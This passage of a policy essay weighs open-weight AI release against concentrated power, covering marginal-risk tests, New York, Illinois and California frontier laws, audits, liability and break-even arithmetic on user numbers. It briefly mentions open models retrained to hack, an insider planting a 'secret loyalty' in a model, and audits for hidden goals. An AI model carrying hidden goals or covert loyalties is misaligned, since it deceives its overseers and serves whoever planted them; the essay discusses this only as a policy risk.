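A single national rule would be simpler to follow, but one regulator is easier for a lobbyist to persuade or a president to threaten than 50 states are. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects to a proposed three-year limit on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

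### Open release and the marginal-risk test

The EU AI Act partially exempts open models. Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions under a free licence don't have to write most of the technical documentation required of closed developers, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models have to assess and reduce the risks whether the weights are open or closed.

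Whether a law should go further depends on how much danger an open model adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues call this marginal risk, the extra risk compared with what people can already do using closed models and older tools such as search engines. Their test has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how.
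2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the increase.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They found that research at the time was too incomplete to show how large the marginal risk was. The trial with 153 beginners has since supplied some evidence on the fourth step in biology, and found no clear effect. In hacking, researchers used an open model to build working attacks from Firefox's security fixes, which is much stronger evidence of a marginal risk.

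The marginal-risk test can mislead when someone applies it to one release at a time. If each new open model makes an attack 10% more likely than the last one did, no single release looks alarming, but after 20 of them the attack is almost seven times as likely (1.1²⁰). The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal. The New York and Illinois laws contain a small marginal-risk test that excludes the risk from information already public "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that another AI model already gives the same instructions.

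### Release without recall

Nobody can recall a published model. Astral Codex Ten points out that even if the developer trains it not to hack, anyone can download the weights and retrain it to hack. The essay nevertheless advises against campaigning for a ban on open weights now. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed a letter supporting open weights in 2026, so a campaign would probably fail. Governments would also react strongly to the first small disaster. AI will make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, and non-state biological attacks have typically killed nobody, so the first AI-assisted attacks might kill very few people.

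This plan works only if the small disaster happens in time. Suppose AI doubles the effectiveness of attacks every four months. Attacks would go from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective in about nine doublings, or three years. If AI-assisted attacks happen once every five years on average, there is about a 55% chance that none happens in those three years (e^−0.6), in which case the first attack could be a very bad one. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges the problem but expects attacks to become more frequent as they become more effective, and expects hacking to alarm governments anyway. A ban could then stop the next model, but the models already on people's computers would remain.

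Peace Magazine's *Shall We Democratize AI?* (2026) describes the same disagreement at a public meeting. Brian von Herzen, a technologist, wanted communities to run their own AI because they "need to be able to bring a gun to a gunfight". Metta Spencer, the moderator, asked how a local model would help if someone released a lethal strain of Ebola in Toronto. She added that students know how a nuclear bomb works but can't get the uranium, whereas anyone can get published weights.

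Von Herzen's best answer was to put the safeguards on synthetic biology rather than AI. An attacker with an open model still needs DNA, and companies that make DNA can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. Attackers who need only software face no such check, so this approach works better against pathogens than against hacking.

### Licences, staged access and thresholds

A licence would let a government refuse permission to train or publish a model. None of the laws in the table gives a government that power. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts and to pay a share of the regulator's costs, but don't require them to prove first that a model is safe.

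Licensing is the most direct way to keep a dangerous ability from terrorists, and Felix's plan to keep such abilities from everyone else would need something like it. But licensing gives officials the power to decide who may build AI, and the Anthropic dispute makes it easy to imagine a president using that power to punish a critic. American licensing also wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing its models' weights.

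Staged access is milder because it gives vetted defenders only a temporary advantage. As in the restricted releases of 2026, they use a model first and fix what they can before everyone else gets it. It becomes a problem for people who fear concentrated power if the later stages never come or if the same few organisations always go first. A law could require published criteria for choosing testers, a way to appeal and a fixed end date. It could also reserve places for the volunteers who maintain widely used software.

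Both licences and staged access require lawmakers to decide which models are dangerous enough to cover. Most use computing power, which is easy to measure but doesn't stay a good guide for long. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models have been trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations so far, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

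Two trends make any fixed computation threshold go out of date. If the largest training runs keep growing about 4.5-fold a year, then in three years they will be about 90 times as large as today's, and a model that only just reaches the threshold will be far behind the leaders. If AI also needs only a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability, then a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today will take less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below even the European threshold. The American threshold would then cover fairly weak models while missing efficient ones with abilities that worry people today. New York made the problem of missing efficient models worse when it dropped distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, from its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

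The revenue threshold protects small developers from the heaviest duties. In New York and Illinois, a company with $100 million in revenue that trains a frontier model has to publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but the main penalties apply only to large developers. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, argues that differing state rules burden small businesses most. That may be true of rules on age verification, which he also criticised, but it is a weak objection to laws that exempt almost every small business. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, a $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue. These laws therefore do little to entrench the leading companies, and the greater danger is that a smaller company publishes a very dangerous model while having few legal duties to the public.

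### Audits that check a company against its own promises

Three states have frontier AI laws, and only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the version the state Senate passed, auditors can see every document they reasonably need, without redactions. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and their pay can't depend on the result. The company must then publish the report, but it may remove trade secrets and security details.

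The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. This is a large weakness because the law lists the subjects a safety framework must cover but mostly lets the company decide how strict to be, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every half hour.

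Some of the law's less prominent duties matter more for concentrated power. Large developers have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, including unreleased ones. They also have to protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". That could stop a rogue employee from inserting a secret loyalty into a model, but perhaps not a chief executive, who could authorise the change. Employees can report dangers anonymously, and the company has to update them every month on what it has done. If a report accuses a director, that director doesn't receive the summary the rest of the board gets.

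Under SB 813, California will approve expert auditors, but no company has to hire one (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the framework, calls it voluntary. AB 1405 sets basic rules for the wider auditing business. From 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws, and they can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). California may end up with better auditors than Illinois, but it may also have fewer audits because companies don't have to hire an auditor.

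Both sides have reasons to support audits, which can show that a company has neglected safeguards against terrorists or that one executive has too much control over a model. *Extreme power concentration* counts alignment audits, which look for hidden goals in a model, and tighter security inside companies among the more practical remedies. But an audit for hidden goals needs deeper access to the model than a paperwork check, and the Illinois law doesn't clearly require that access.

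### Why liability works badly for catastrophes

Liability makes a company more careful when it expects to pay for the harm it causes. It works less well for catastrophes because no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $5 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $50 million, so it might release the model despite the much larger expected harm to everyone else. Compulsory insurance would help, though insurers may refuse to cover the largest risks.

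Strict liability for developers could end the release of capable open models, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw them once they are released. Verdon would avoid this by holding the deployer liable instead. Buterin would hold developers liable as well, which would deter careless releases better but discourage open releases more.

Recent American laws do little to settle the question. The New York and Illinois laws let only the attorney general sue under them, though victims may still have claims under older law. In California, a company sued for harming someone can show that it was audited under SB 813's standards, and the court must treat this as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies a reason to pay for audits the law doesn't require.

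The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), proposed in February, is more generous to developers. It would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. That would favour the companies but do little to address either side's fears, since a careless developer could escape liability by publishing documents.

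### More competitors, more computers and better-informed judges

Competition policy can stop one company from buying its rivals or the chips they need. This reduces companies' power over citizens and governments, but also gives a government more suppliers to turn to if one refuses an order. Rivals in a close race may also cut back on testing, which worries people who fear terrorist attacks. Regulators could let competitors share information about dangers while still forbidding them to agree on prices or output.

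*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that competition authorities should let journalists, researchers and other producers of information bargain together. Because anyone can copy information almost for free, its price in a competitive market tends towards zero, and companies with the computers to exploit it keep most of the value. If the producers could withhold their data together, AI companies would still depend on them. The paper argues that open models alone may not spread power, because the leading companies could stay ahead and profiting from a model takes money. Collective bargaining could backfire, though, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for data that a start-up can't. The producers will also lose their leverage if AI no longer needs new human work.

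Public computing power would help people who have a model but nothing to run it on. California's frontier law creates a public cloud called CalCompute, and New York supports a university consortium called Empire AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A bill in Illinois proposes something similar (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*). New York also exempts Empire AI and universities' academic research from the RAISE Act. These projects are useful for testing models and training experts, but they are tiny compared with the leaders. New York launched Empire AI with about $400 million, which is roughly what the four biggest spenders together plan to spend every five hours in 2026. A public operator can also screen for dangerous requests, but that gives it some control over what users do.

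Guaranteed access would give good AI to legislatures, courts and auditors, whose job is to restrain the powerful. A legislative committee could use it to go through thousands of military contracts, and a judge could use it to test a company's technical claims. These institutions would need models from more than one supplier, because a judge shouldn't have to rely on a company's own AI to decide a case against that company. In a legislature, each party would need its own access, or the majority could deny it to the opposition. None of these five laws guarantees anything like this for judges or legislators, and the Illinois auditors get access to a company's materials rather than its best AI.

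### How many users are too many?

A rough calculation shows why the two sides disagree about wider access. Suppose a closed group controls a dangerous model and has a 1% chance each year of abusing its power catastrophically. Opening the model would remove that danger, but each outside user would have a one in ten million chance each year of causing a catastrophe of the same size. While the total stays small, the risk from outsiders is roughly their number times the risk from each, so the expected harms match when

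*N* = 0.01 / 0.0000001 = 100,000

Opening the model is safer than keeping it closed only if there are fewer than 100,000 outside users. The table shows how this break-even number changes when each risk is ten times higher or lower.

| Yearly risk of abuse by the group | Each user: 1 in 1 million | Each user: 1 in 10 million | Each user: 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
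| 1% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

Nobody has evidence good enough to rule out any of these combinations. Someone who distrusts rulers and thinks most people are harmless will start near the bottom right and accept ten million users, while someone who trusts institutions and fears a few fanatics will start near the top left and stop at 1,000. They agree on the arithmetic, so their answers depend almost entirely on the assumptions they started with.

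The example also assumes that opening the model removes all the danger of abuse. This overstates the benefit, because a citizen with a model can't do much against an army. If opening it removed only a fifth of the danger, every number in the table would fall to a fifth of its value.

Access is much easier to justify for a few people who can check the group. In the middle case, 500 judges, legislative staff and auditors would add a risk of 0.005% a year, so giving them access is worthwhile if they cut the group's 1% risk of abuse by more than one part in 200. Even in the top left case, they would only have to halve the risk of abuse, and vetted people should be less dangerous than average users.

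### When the harms are unequal

The two catastrophes may not be equally bad. If each did the same harm per year, but the tyranny lasted 50 years and society recovered from the attack in five, the tyranny would be ten times worse and the limit in the middle case would be a million users. If the attack was a pathogen from which civilisation never recovered, and the tyranny ended when the ruler died, the attack might be 100 times worse and the limit would fall to 1,000. AI could make either harm permanent, so reversibility doesn't automatically favour one side.

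Uncertainty about the risk does favour waiting before deciding whether to open access. Suppose a government is deciding whether to give 100,000 people access to a model. Each person's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is either one in a million or one in 100 million, and the government considers the two equally likely. If the model stays closed, the group with access has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe by abusing it. Over ten years, the average chance of catastrophe is 32% if the government opens the model at once and about 10% if it keeps the model closed. If a year of research could reveal which risk is right, the government could wait and then open the model only if that was safer, which would reduce the chance to about 6%.

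The case for waiting fails if nobody learns anything from a year of research. It also weakens if the group with access uses that year to make itself impossible to remove, because then the decision to withhold the model can't be reversed either. A government that withholds a model for safety reasons therefore needs a date for reviewing the decision and someone outside the group with the power to overrule it.

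### What both sides could support

Several measures make sense whichever view is right. Securing unreleased weights makes it harder for terrorists to steal a model and for an insider to tamper with one. The public can learn from incident reports about attacks by strangers and about companies that hide their failures. Whistleblowers can reveal weak safeguards or an executive's secret plan. Faster software repairs, cleaner indoor air and checks on DNA orders make attacks less likely to succeed, which reduces the demand for a powerful protector. Forethought's proposal to share military AI among several oversight bodies would also give terrorists almost nothing.

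These measures still have drawbacks. A state could use its DNA records to monitor scientists it dislikes, and strong security helps a leading company keep its lead. But supporters of open AI and supporters of restrictions could both accept most of the measures without giving up what they care about.

The hardest choices concern abilities that help both attackers and defenders. Hacking is the clearest case, because the same open model helps volunteers repair software and helps criminals attack it. Anthropic has supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". But Astral Codex Ten reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's position may soon exclude the best open models.

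One compromise would be a compulsory delay that gave defenders six months to use a model before its developer could publish the weights. The delay would also widen the power gradient. With a four-month lag and a four-month doubling time, an extra six months would raise the leaders' advantage from a factor of 2 to 5.7. A country whose developers ignored the delay would also gain on everyone who obeyed it.
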